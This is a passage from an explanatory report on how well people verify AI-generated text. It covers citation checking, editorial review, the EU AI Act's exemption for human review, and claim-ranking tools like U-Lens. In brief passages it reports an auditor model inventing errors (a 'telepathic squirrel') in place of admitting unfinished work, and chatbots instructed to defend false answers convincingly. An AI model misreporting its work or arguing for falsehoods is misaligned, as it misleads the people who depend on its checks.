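The 37% is also low, given that the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opens a page may still miss the right line, misunderstand it or believe the AI instead. People did somewhat better in a smaller study by the same team, where 16 participants described their thoughts aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources in 30 cases and still accepted a wrong answer in four of them. But they knew a researcher was watching, which may also be why they opened links much more often.

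People's own reports of checking can be misleading too. In the experiment on hedges, people reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some seem to have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, that was enough.

Contradictions within an explanation gave people another way to notice mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.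 The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap. A better model may leave fewer of these clues, making its remaining errors harder to notice.

### Citations that don't support the claim

If most people don't open a link, its presence may influence them more than its content. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, found by searching the web for the finished answer. Others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about dinosaurs might cite a page about mortgages.

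Average trust was 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance, so a tool gains little trust by citing more than one source. The paper's figures only weakly support its claim that even random citations increased trust. After adjustment for characteristics such as age and education, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, an increase that could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

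Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if a person moved the mouse over it to see the web address. People checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. They gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether they checked because they were suspicious or became suspicious after checking. People who uncovered a random citation didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions. They seem to have treated the random citation as a fault in one answer, even though it was a reason to doubt all the citations.

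A hedge might encourage people to look at the source. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* reports a pilot study in which six people were given quiz answers with a button for viewing the source. They opened the source for 30% of plain answers and 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure". After looking, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

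This result comes from six participants, so it does little more than justify a larger study. It also measures something slightly different from catching errors, because half of the AI's answers were right and an unrelated source doesn't make a right answer wrong. People who rejected nearly everything with a bad citation must have rejected some true statements. A blogger still needs to fix an irrelevant citation, though, even if the claim is true.

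### Passages, explanations and whole documents

Opening a page and finding the relevant line takes time, so a tool could show the line directly. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed asked for this because an excerpt shows exactly which part of the source the answer is based on. Alternatively, a model could read the source and explain whether the claim is right, which saves even more time.

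Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with 162 people. Participants judged 15 details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third had an explanation written by a model.

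| Support | Time per judgement | Details accepted | Right judgements | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 72% | 86% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 65% | 83% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 87% | 81% | 40% |

The last column is a calculation from the two before it. Wrong details that people reject count as right judgements but not as acceptances, while wrong details that people accept do the opposite. All other judgements affect both totals equally. With 30% of the details wrong, this gives

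errors caught = ½ × [1 + (right judgements − details accepted)/0.3]

For the explanation group, that is ½ × [1 + (0.808 − 0.865)/0.3], or about 40%. This is approximate, but it fits the study's finding that this group was significantly worse than the others at spotting wrong details.

The explanations saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy could be chance. But people with explanations missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy stayed close to the passage group's because they accepted about 98% of the correct details, compared with 84% in that group. A writer who wants to remove false claims would do much better with passages, but would also question some true ones.

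Explanations also increased misplaced trust in the AI that produced the details. People who had explanations rated their trust in that AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group. They didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages.

The set-up made the explanations unusually misleading. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each detail and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the detail even if it was wrong. It sometimes objected anyway, and the researchers kept those responses. A model that looked for evidence on both sides might mislead people less, so the experiment is better evidence against one-sided explanations than against all automated checking.

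The type of claim also mattered. For simple details, such as a study's location, people were about equally accurate with all three kinds of support. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than those with explanations. They were also slightly more accurate than those with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. A short excerpt can confirm a date but may leave out a condition or exception that changes the meaning of a summary. A blogger therefore has more reason to open the whole document when summing up a study in one sentence than when checking a simple detail.

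Connecting each statement to the material behind it can also backfire. *HoT*, the method that colours the facts an answer takes from the user's question, cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds. It helped people with limited time recognise right answers but tended to make wrong answers more believable. The coloured links show where a fact came from, but not whether the model used it properly. For example, if a blogger's notes say that tickets are £8 for adults and free for under-16s, a draft might say that two adults and two ten-year-olds pay £32. Every number needed for the sum can be traced to the notes, but the total should be £16.

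The same method can also reduce the number of errors a model makes. It lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's average hallucination score across five tests from 21 to 15. A tool might therefore use the method while writing and hide the colours from the person checking the text.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) also found that explanations can take attention away from evidence. People judging factual claims with AI help used the underlying evidence in every version of the experiment, but less often when they had a written explanation. They still turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. They also tried to work out how reliable each source was, even though the study deliberately hid the sources' names.

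In the case of the Gull Point lighthouse, an excerpt from the travel site that credits James Orme would only seem to confirm the mistake. If the tool also showed the publisher's name, the blogger might notice where the evidence came from and look for a better source.

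## Does human review before publication stop errors?

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book that warns about AI's effect on truth, was published in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations. The text had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, according to his article *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). Five days after publication, a New York Times reporter phoned him about the source of a quotation.

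Rosenbaum's editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. He writes that dead links and unsourced quotations were easy to spot, but some errors that read smoothly got through, including words that the journalist Kara Swisher never said. He maintains that he wrote the book himself and used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He also believes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If so, an editor could have confirmed a quotation in one round and passed an altered version in the next, so only a check after the last change would cover the printed text.

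The same problem occurred in a much shorter text, an editorial about attacks on academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's two editors and deputy editor published it in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references cited articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or author (Retraction Watch, *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*, 2026). The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors for details and retracted the editorial on 12 November because their replies didn't resolve the problem (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026). Fake references are common in AI drafts, but they don't prove that AI wrote any of this editorial. Either way, the people responsible for the journal's standards put their names to references with errors that a library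 search would have revealed.

Someone who says they checked a draft may have done any of three things:

- They read it for sense, looking for unclear sentences, contradictions and anything implausible.
- They approved it, which means they had the authority to publish it and used that authority, perhaps after a close reading and perhaps after none.
- They verified it by comparing each claim with evidence from outside the draft.

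The sentence about the Gull Point lighthouse credits the wrong designer and includes an invented statistic about foreign visitors. An editor could approve it in seconds, and one reading for sense would pass it because nothing in it is odd. An editor who checked the facts could find the real designer and learn that nobody has counted the visitors. A publisher can truthfully describe the sentence as "reviewed by a human" whether the editor approved it in seconds, read it for sense or checked its facts.

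### Why reading for sense misses false statements

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI text. Readers' brain responses to hallucinated words differed from their responses to other words only when they correctly recognised the hallucination. Each person saw few hallucinated words, so the researchers could have missed a weaker response to the ones people didn't recognise, but the result gives editors no reason to rely on a feeling that something is wrong when they can't say what.

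In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether AI or a person had written them. They changed the AI abstracts less, though editors with doctorates made larger changes to them. Fewer changes don't necessarily mean more missed errors, since a clear abstract needs less work. Editors also felt more confident in their edits when an abstract read more smoothly.

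The wording of a draft can influence how someone revises it. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines beginners who edited AI-written audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. They could fix one error in a description and leave another. Most of them kept certain subtle errors, particularly about where things were. One draft mentioned chili sauce, a detail the model had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editors couldn't see where the detail came from because the editing tool didn't show the YouTube description.

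Professional experience didn't prevent similar lapses in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a study of journalists who used AI to turn articles into short scripted videos. An editor found six major problems and eight minor ones in six videos made by two television journalists. AI had introduced four of the major problems and five of the minor ones, and the journalists had filmed all nine. Most were quality faults, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. In one script, a character proposed to start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

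Both journalists improved quickly once the editor pointed out what to look for, and their third videos needed no changes. Five student journalists in the same study also needed major edits to their first videos and fewer to later ones. Padding is easier to learn to spot than a false date, though, because it is visible on the page.

### How many errors reviewers find

To measure how well review works, researchers need to count errors before and after it:

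share of errors removed = 1 − (errors after review / errors before review)

Most evidence about published text covers only the errors left after review. For example, the newspaper audit that found errors in 41% of AI-labelled articles can't show how many errors editors had already removed.

Some medical notes have error counts from both before and after human review. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. This is good evidence that review can work, but the errors were probably easier to catch than those in a blog post. A misheard word often makes a sentence odd, and a clinician who was at the consultation knows what the patient said. Omissions were harder to notice because the reviewer had to remember something that wasn't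 on the page.

People find fewer errors when they have to judge an answer against a document they haven't read. The number they find also depends on the evidence they are given. In Irons and colleagues' study of threatened animals, reviewers who had the full article caught nearly twice as many wrong details as those who had only a model's explanation.

Review also misses many errors that people make without AI. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers ran an AI checker on 60 published papers about AI and examined each of the 316 possible mistakes it reported. They confirmed 263, or more than four per paper, and judged 86 of them substantive. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of planted mistakes. If it found natural mistakes at the same rate, the papers contained about 438 (263/0.6), or more than seven each. Peer reviewers mostly assess a paper's argument and methods, so it isn't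 surprising that they miss wrong numbers and cross-references. An AI draft that goes through the same kind of review can keep mistakes made by both the model and the person who prepared it.

### Expertise, haste and a run of good answers

Expert reviewers resist wrong AI output better than less expert ones, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the experiment with the clearest figures, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

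| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much that run of good answers contributed. Rating an image is also different from checking a paragraph. But the situation resembles that of a blogger who reads the eleventh AI draft with less suspicion after the first ten turned out fine.

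Subject knowledge probably helps more than general editing skill. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often. People also deferred to AI more as its output became harder to check. A local historian might know that James Orme didn't design the lighthouse, while a skilled copy-editor from another country would have no reason to question his name.

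Direct evidence that time pressure makes matters worse is limited, though it seems certain to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which surveys 140 studies, lists time pressure among the things that can lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions, but doesn't quantify the effect. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people 15 minutes for each of several tasks. One was to summarise a 700-word science article with a chatbot instructed to introduce 11 false details. Another was to plan a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot primed with 20 false statements, such as wrong admission prices. Everyone had a time limit, so the study shows how people behaved when time was short but can't isolate the effect of haste.

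On the trip task, people who kept many of the errors typically pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few pasted one to three a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. No one who read the task or article closely before turning to the chatbot was in the groups with high overreliance. Careful people may be more likely both to read first and to avoid overreliance, so making everyone read first might not have the same effect, though it would be easy to try.

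In a third task, ranking survival equipment, Liu and colleagues identified a group who hesitated for a long time, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its wrong ranking anyway. The chatbot had instructions to defend that ranking with convincing reasons. Ordinary models have no such instructions, but they can also produce reasons for a false statement, so asking the model that wrote a draft whether it is right doesn't verify the draft.

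Reviewers may also tire. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), people judged whether news items were real and whether AI had written them. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, when people increasingly called items fake. The 1,054 participants made only 2,318 judgements, just over two each on average, so the results for later items must come from a small number of people. *Industrialized Deception* (2026), which describes related research, reports that sustained exposure lowered the detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since people who call more items fake should catch more fakes, and neither is a sound basis for planning editors' shifts.

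### A second reader, or a second model

If each reader has a chance d of catching an error, and the readers work independently, then n readers catch it with probability

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each reader has a 50% chance of catching a clumsy error, the chance that at least one of five readers catches it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If each reader has only a 2% chance of catching an invented quotation that sounds exactly like its supposed speaker, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. These rates are hypothetical, but they suggest how five rounds of reading could have fixed the broken links in Rosenbaum's book but missed the plausible invented quotations. One person looking up each quotation would probably have found more of the invented ones than another five readers. In practice the gain from extra readers may be even smaller, because an editor who knows that a colleague has already read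 the draft may read it less closely.

A second reader can also be a model, and different models seem to miss different errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, which matches the experience with medical notes. He didn't measure false alarms, and combining the systems' reports would combine their false alarms too, so a person still has to go through the list.

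That list may include faults that don't exist. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had a model look for errors they had planted in documents. It found 50% of them when it checked one document at a time and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large batches. The model invented errors in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel", instead of reporting that it hadn't finished. Like human readers, it found absurd insertions more often (75%) than reversed meanings (50%).

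Parekh and colleagues recommend giving a model only small batches and using ordinary software to confirm that every passage it flags is in the text. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it only filters out flags on passages that don't exist and doesn't recover the errors the model missed. A model that checks the Gull Point sentence from memory may also have learned the wrong designer from the same copied web pages as the model that wrote it.

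### Designs that make reviewers do the work

Since people so often accept what they read, some researchers have tried to make acceptance harder with cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that require a person to think before going on. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos introduced them to research on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. Some had to answer before they saw the system's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

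These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's advice did. But people tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. A blogger who dislikes a compulsory step in a writing tool can switch it off or use another tool.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working out the answer alone. On that evidence, making a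 source easy to check may help more than making the reader pause.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most of this research concerns decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Writing is harder to fit into that form. A blogger can say who designed a lighthouse before seeing the model's answer, but can't do the same for 40 claims they have never thought about. Writing an outline first is more practical, and some of the more careful participants in the study by Liu and colleagues did this in their heads. Comparing the draft with an outline could expose an omission, though it won't reveal a false date.

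Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing designs on writing directly. Their 214 participants reviewed AI output for five tasks, including an essay, a summary of a news article and a set of meeting minutes. For each task they saw the model's plan of steps and the draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained one planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. The participants fell into four groups, which did different things before giving their final verdict:

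- One group only clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- One had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan.
- One had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- One had to answer both sets of questions.

People who looked for assumptions gave accurate feedback most often and accepted flawed output least often. Those who considered what might go wrong did worst on both measures, although people rated that exercise as more helpful. The differences between these two groups were statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". So the experiment doesn't show that forced questions work better than ordinary review.

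In the paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the result is the opposite. Looking for assumptions cut the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with clicking "Proceed". The comparison between tasks also reverses, with people less accurate on output with errors in the first analysis and more accurate on it in the second. An accidental swap of the codes for right and wrong answers would explain both reversals, but the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent and doesn't explain the conflict. Until somebody resolves it, the benefit of these questions is unproven.

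The groups reported similar mental workloads, so a question or two about a plan doesn't seem to add much mental effort. But a question about an article's plan may not help the reader notice a false date in the text.

A publisher could go further and require evidence for each claim, such as a link to a source and the sentence that supports the claim. None of these experiments tested such a rule. It would have stopped the journal editorial, because the editorial cited nonexistent articles that no one could have linked to. It would work less well if editors pasted in links without reading them, since a real source may not support the claim, as in the KPMG report.

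Records can also show that an organisation planned a check without showing that anyone did it. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026), in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*, describe their firm's process for producing training courses with AI, which includes automated checks followed by approval from subject experts. An automated pass found no invalid references among the 268 it checked for consistency between chapters, but the expert approval was "fully specified but not yet fully evidenced in execution records". Few publishers disclose this so openly, and a rule requiring evidence for each claim would at least show when a planned check has no record of being done.

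Verification takes time even in good conditions. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study needed 46 seconds per judgement with the right article in front of them. At that speed, checking a post with 40 claims would take about half an hour, not counting the search for sources. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written note, according to *For the record*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), about a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, reports that correcting AI drafts can take up doctors' time. A publisher that adopts AI to work faster will obviously be tempted to approve posts without verifying them.

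### Rules that rely on review

Newsroom rules on AI often cover how staff use it in more detail than how anyone should check the result. The Australian news site Crikey withdrew several articles whose author had broken its rules by using ChatGPT during editing. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. Tobitt's running list for Press Gazette includes both cases. A ban on such use can reduce AI errors if writers obey it, but editors had evidently read and approved these articles without noticing the AI use.

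The Mississippi Free Press had a similar experience with a column by an author who didn't exist. Nothing seemed suspicious until the supposed author sent an invoice with a different name on it. Wired had caught a fake freelance journalist the same way a year earlier. Both newsrooms discovered the fake author while handling payment, after reading the copy had revealed nothing.

Other publishers allow AI drafts and promise review. Glenn Kessler, who spent nearly 15 years rating the truthfulness of politicians' statements, is launching a news platform called Sourcebase News with the journalist Ron Suskind. Some of its articles will start as AI text, and Kessler (2026) promises in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* that experienced journalists will have "edited and verified" it. "Verified" is a stronger commitment than many notices make. A sample notice in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*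 (2026), written for an experiment on readers' trust, states that a human journalist had "reviewed, edited, and approved" all the content. A reader could easily take that to mean somebody had checked the facts, but an editor could honestly sign it after reading only for sense.

Platforms ask for even less for scripts. When YouTube introduced labels for realistic AI-altered video in March 2024, it told creators they didn't need to disclose using AI to generate scripts or ideas. The rule covered fake scenes but not the accuracy of the narration, so a narrator could read out a wholly AI-written history of a lighthouse without a label or any review.

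Human review can exempt a text from a disclosure rule in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 50(4), anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that the text is artificially generated or manipulated. The duty doesn't apply if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also doesn't apply to uses that the law authorises in criminal investigations. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these rules from 2 August 2026.

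This rule doesn't cover a thriller script, which isn't meant to inform the public, or a hobby blog, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. It clearly covers a news site's AI-written report on a council budget. A travel company's post about lighthouses is harder to classify, because it's debatable whether opening times are a matter of public interest.

Neither of the exemption's two conditions concerns accuracy. Article 50(4) doesn't say how thorough the review must be or whether the reviewer has to check any facts. If AI had drafted the whole of *The Future of Truth*, its five editorial rounds and named publisher would very probably have satisfied both conditions, even with all 26 quotations still in place. A less careful publisher could have an editor skim each article and approve it, and could fairly argue that this was human review.

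This is less of a flaw if the rule is meant to tell people when nobody takes responsibility for a text. A label wouldn't have corrected the quotations either, and general warnings about AI do little to help readers find particular errors. The exemption also spares a newspaper from putting the same label on a carefully edited report and on output that nobody has read. But readers may come to assume that unlabeled text has been verified, which the law doesn't require.

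### What a responsible person adds

Review can be useful even when it misses errors, because it leaves somebody answerable for them. The Times reporter could phone the author, Rosenbaum, who accepted responsibility and has corrected the Swisher quotation in a new edition after confirming the wording with her. Taylor & Francis could demand an explanation from three named authors and withdraw their editorial when they didn't provide one. By contrast, the Electronic Frontier Foundation got no answer from News-USA Today about its invented experts.

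Accountability might also prevent errors by giving people a reason to check. Kessler's argument for trusting his new site depends largely on this, since he and Suskind have long careers at stake. The argument is plausible, but the cases here don't test it. Rosenbaum, writing a book about truth, and the editors writing in their own journal also had reputations at stake, but a strong motive to avoid errors doesn't help people notice the ones that look right.

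Holding an editor responsible for errors is fair only if the editor has a real chance of finding them. Suppose a site has one editor approve 60 AI articles in an eight-hour day. That leaves eight minutes per article, enough to check about ten claims at 46 seconds each if the sources are already open. Readers can complain to the editor named at the bottom of the article, but by setting the quota, the company decided how much checking takes place.

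## How can a writing tool direct limited checking time?

When an editor has time to check only some claims, choosing them at random works badly in a long draft. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a draft that is equally likely to contain no errors or two false claims. An editor who checks claims at random and finds nothing wrong needs to have checked 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be 80% sure that the draft is clean. If the 80-claim draft does contain two false claims, five random checks have only about a 12% chance of finding at least one.

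Few people would check 40 claims. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking AI output, 75% said they checked it at least sometimes. Those who didn't said the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI or checking took too long. One wrote that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI" and asked for quick, easy ways to check. Respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes. They preferred advice to double-check, and some wanted to know exactly how to do this.

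### How U-Lens picks and explains its targets

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of a long AI answer and suggests a check for each. They first watched 12 people read AI text and mark whatever seemed uncertain, which ranged from a single date to a whole paragraph. One reader noticed that a text described astronomers observing something in 1054 but first detecting it in 1968.

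U-Lens therefore looks for short phrases, sentences, longer passages, conflicts within a sentence and conflicts between sentences. For the first three, a small statistical model estimates the chance that the text is unsupported. The model uses the kind of target and six numbers recorded while the language model was writing, such as its highest uncertainty about any token in the passage. On new text, this estimate had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but only 0.65 for sentences. For conflicts, U-Lens uses a language model's confidence that the parts conflict.

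The targets appear in a list, with the most doubtful at the top. Clicking on one opens a card showing what might be wrong (such as a mix-up between two places), what evidence would settle the question, and a recommended next step. This could be searching the web, asking the same model or a different one, postponing the decision, or dropping the claim. Users can hide low-ranked targets and ask for shorter or simpler explanations.

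U-Lens doesn't search the web to write these cards, so each explanation is only a guess about what to look for. This may be less risky than it sounds, because U-Lens recommends where to look but leaves the verdict to the user. In the study by Irons and colleagues, participants missed most errors when a model explained why an answer was right. The study cites earlier research on automation, which found that people often do better when software gathers information for them, but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision.

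### What people did with five checks

Mei and colleagues tested the tool on 18 people, who imagined passing background material to a teammate on a group assignment. Each person reviewed two AI-written texts, one with U-Lens and one with each sentence's estimated support labelled low, medium or high. They could make up to five checks per text, using the relevant Wikipedia page, the model that wrote the text or another model.

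| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Checks spent on correct text, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Right judgements | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

The difference in right judgements could be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. About two thirds of the time saved came from faster checks. Ten people said the tool helped them word a question or know what to look for on a web page. They chose its main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks, so they didn't follow it blindly.

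The table suggests that people caught more errors with U-Lens, even though their judgement didn't clearly improve. The averages for checks and judgements seem to cover 16 people, since 0.13 is 2/16 and no whole number divided by 18 rounds to it. That would make 80 checks with each tool:

- With U-Lens, 78 checks went to errors and 2 to correct text. People judged 58 of the 80 correctly, so they recognised at least 56 errors.
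- With sentence labels, 52 checks went to errors and 28 to correct text. People judged 50 of the 80 correctly, so they recognised at most 50 errors. If they were equally accurate on right and wrong text, the number was about 33.

So the gain came mostly from directing the checks better. People using U-Lens still misjudged at least 20 of the 78 errors they examined, even with the right encyclopedia page available.

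Other writers may find that many items at the top of such a list are correct. In the researchers' test data, 19% of the targets were wrong. At that rate, with an AUROC of 0.73 and assuming bell-shaped scores, about half of the top-ranked tenth would be errors. The texts in the experiment may have contained more errors than usual, because the researchers left out nearly flawless ones. People could also skip targets they thought were right.

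The comparison also put the sentence labels at some disadvantage, because the scoring model was least accurate on whole sentences. U-Lens added a ranked list and explanations as well, so the experiment can't show which feature helped most.

Six participants worried about reading in fragments or neglecting the rest of the text. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another instead spent extra time looking for anything the tool had missed. The results don't include how many errors remained in the finished texts, so it's unclear whether neglect cancelled out some of the gain.

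The sample was also small, and the participants were 18 to 26 and apparently mostly students. Each used the tool once, on a biography, a historical event or a scientific topic. A professional editor might already know where to look and gain less from the tool. U-Lens needs numbers from inside the model, so it can't work the same way with a chatbot that doesn't provide them.

### Other tools for long drafts

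*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) instead uses agreement between repeated answers. It puts a small bar next to each keyword in a draft. Blue shows how many other answers agree with the keyword, and orange shows how many contradict it. Clicking the bar shows the alternatives and the sentences they come from, and editing the draft updates the bars.

Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone. They deleted some doubtful details and made others less specific. One person changed "2007" to "2000s", and others shortened "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because every alternative was in that state. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people removed more errors with the tool than they would have without it.

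A writer who edits until all the orange bars turn blue has made the text match what the model usually writes, which may be false. The bar for James Orme, the wrong designer that the model gives every time for the Gull Point lighthouse, would be completely blue. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." Three of the ten participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

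*Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, a writing tool that avoids this problem by flagging new information instead of measuring doubt. When the model suggests an edit, it also indicates whether the edit adds information the writer didn't supply. It seems good at this, agreeing with a human label in 195 of 200 cases. If the information is new, the tool shows a warning and a button that suggests web searches. A separate audit view later highlights everything the model added. InkSync would therefore warn about James Orme no matter how sure the model was.

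In the test, 35 people customised travel emails with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to suggest false details about half the time. People kept out 43.5% of the wrong edits with the warnings and searches, compared with 23.4% without them. When someone also audited the finished email, the two steps together prevented or detected 73% of the errors, so the auditor must have caught about half of those that remained. Checks took 44 seconds on average.

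These figures come from short emails and five-minute tasks, and participants seem to have used the plain version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The method also helps less when a model writes the whole draft, because nearly all the text is new and the writer must again choose which of 40 or 80 claims to check.

However a tool chooses which claims to check, it should let writers add others. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of 22 people checking data-driven articles, participants marked 161 claims for attention. Software had detected 88 of them, and participants added the other 73 by hand.

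### Adding harm and time

U-Lens ranks its main list by doubt alone, but the people whom Mei and colleagues watched also considered what was at stake and how long a check would take. They often ignored a doubtful detail if it didn't matter much or would be hard to look up. A tool could do the same by giving each claim a score:

score = p × h / t

Here p is the chance that the claim is wrong, h is the harm if it is published and wrong, and t is the time in minutes needed to check it. If the check reliably finds any error, the score is the average harm that each minute of checking prevents.

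A claim with a 40% chance of being wrong, a harm of 1 and a two-minute check scores 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20. A second claim with only a 10% chance of being wrong, but a harm of 10 and a four-minute check, scores 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.25, so it comes first.

Professional fact-checkers already consider harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, considers whether a claim could make people's lives worse. Public interest is another common criterion, according to *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024), a survey of research on choosing claims to check. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (2026), which covers false claims during disasters, rates a claim's severity by how harmful and how believable it is. A blogger could reasonably give a lower h to a mistake so absurd that no reader would believe it.

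Software can estimate p, but it shouldn't set p close to zero just because a model is confident. In the SpanUQ test described earlier, about 6% of the claims that repeated answers rarely contradicted were false. The time t depends mostly on whether the source is at hand. A check took 44 seconds with InkSync's suggested searches and nearly three minutes with U-Lens. Only the writer can judge h, because it depends on the audience and what they might do after reading.

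### A blog post and a documentary

Suppose a blogger has ten minutes to check a short post about visiting Gull Point. The numbers below are invented.

| Claim | Chance of being wrong | Harm | Minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opens at ten every day | 20% | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Visitors can cross the causeway safely at any hour | 10% | 20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A quotation from the head guide | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
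| The lighthouse was first lit in 1884 | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 62% of visitors come from abroad | 60% | 1 | 5 | 0.12 |
| James Orme designed the lighthouse | 6% | 2 | 4 | 0.03 |

Checking the top three claims takes exactly ten minutes and, if it catches any errors they contain, prevents 5.3 of the 6.3 points of expected harm in the post. A list ranked by doubt alone would begin with the statistic and the quotation. Checking those two also takes ten minutes but prevents only 3.1 points, and it leaves the claim about the causeway unchecked, although a mistake there could endanger someone.

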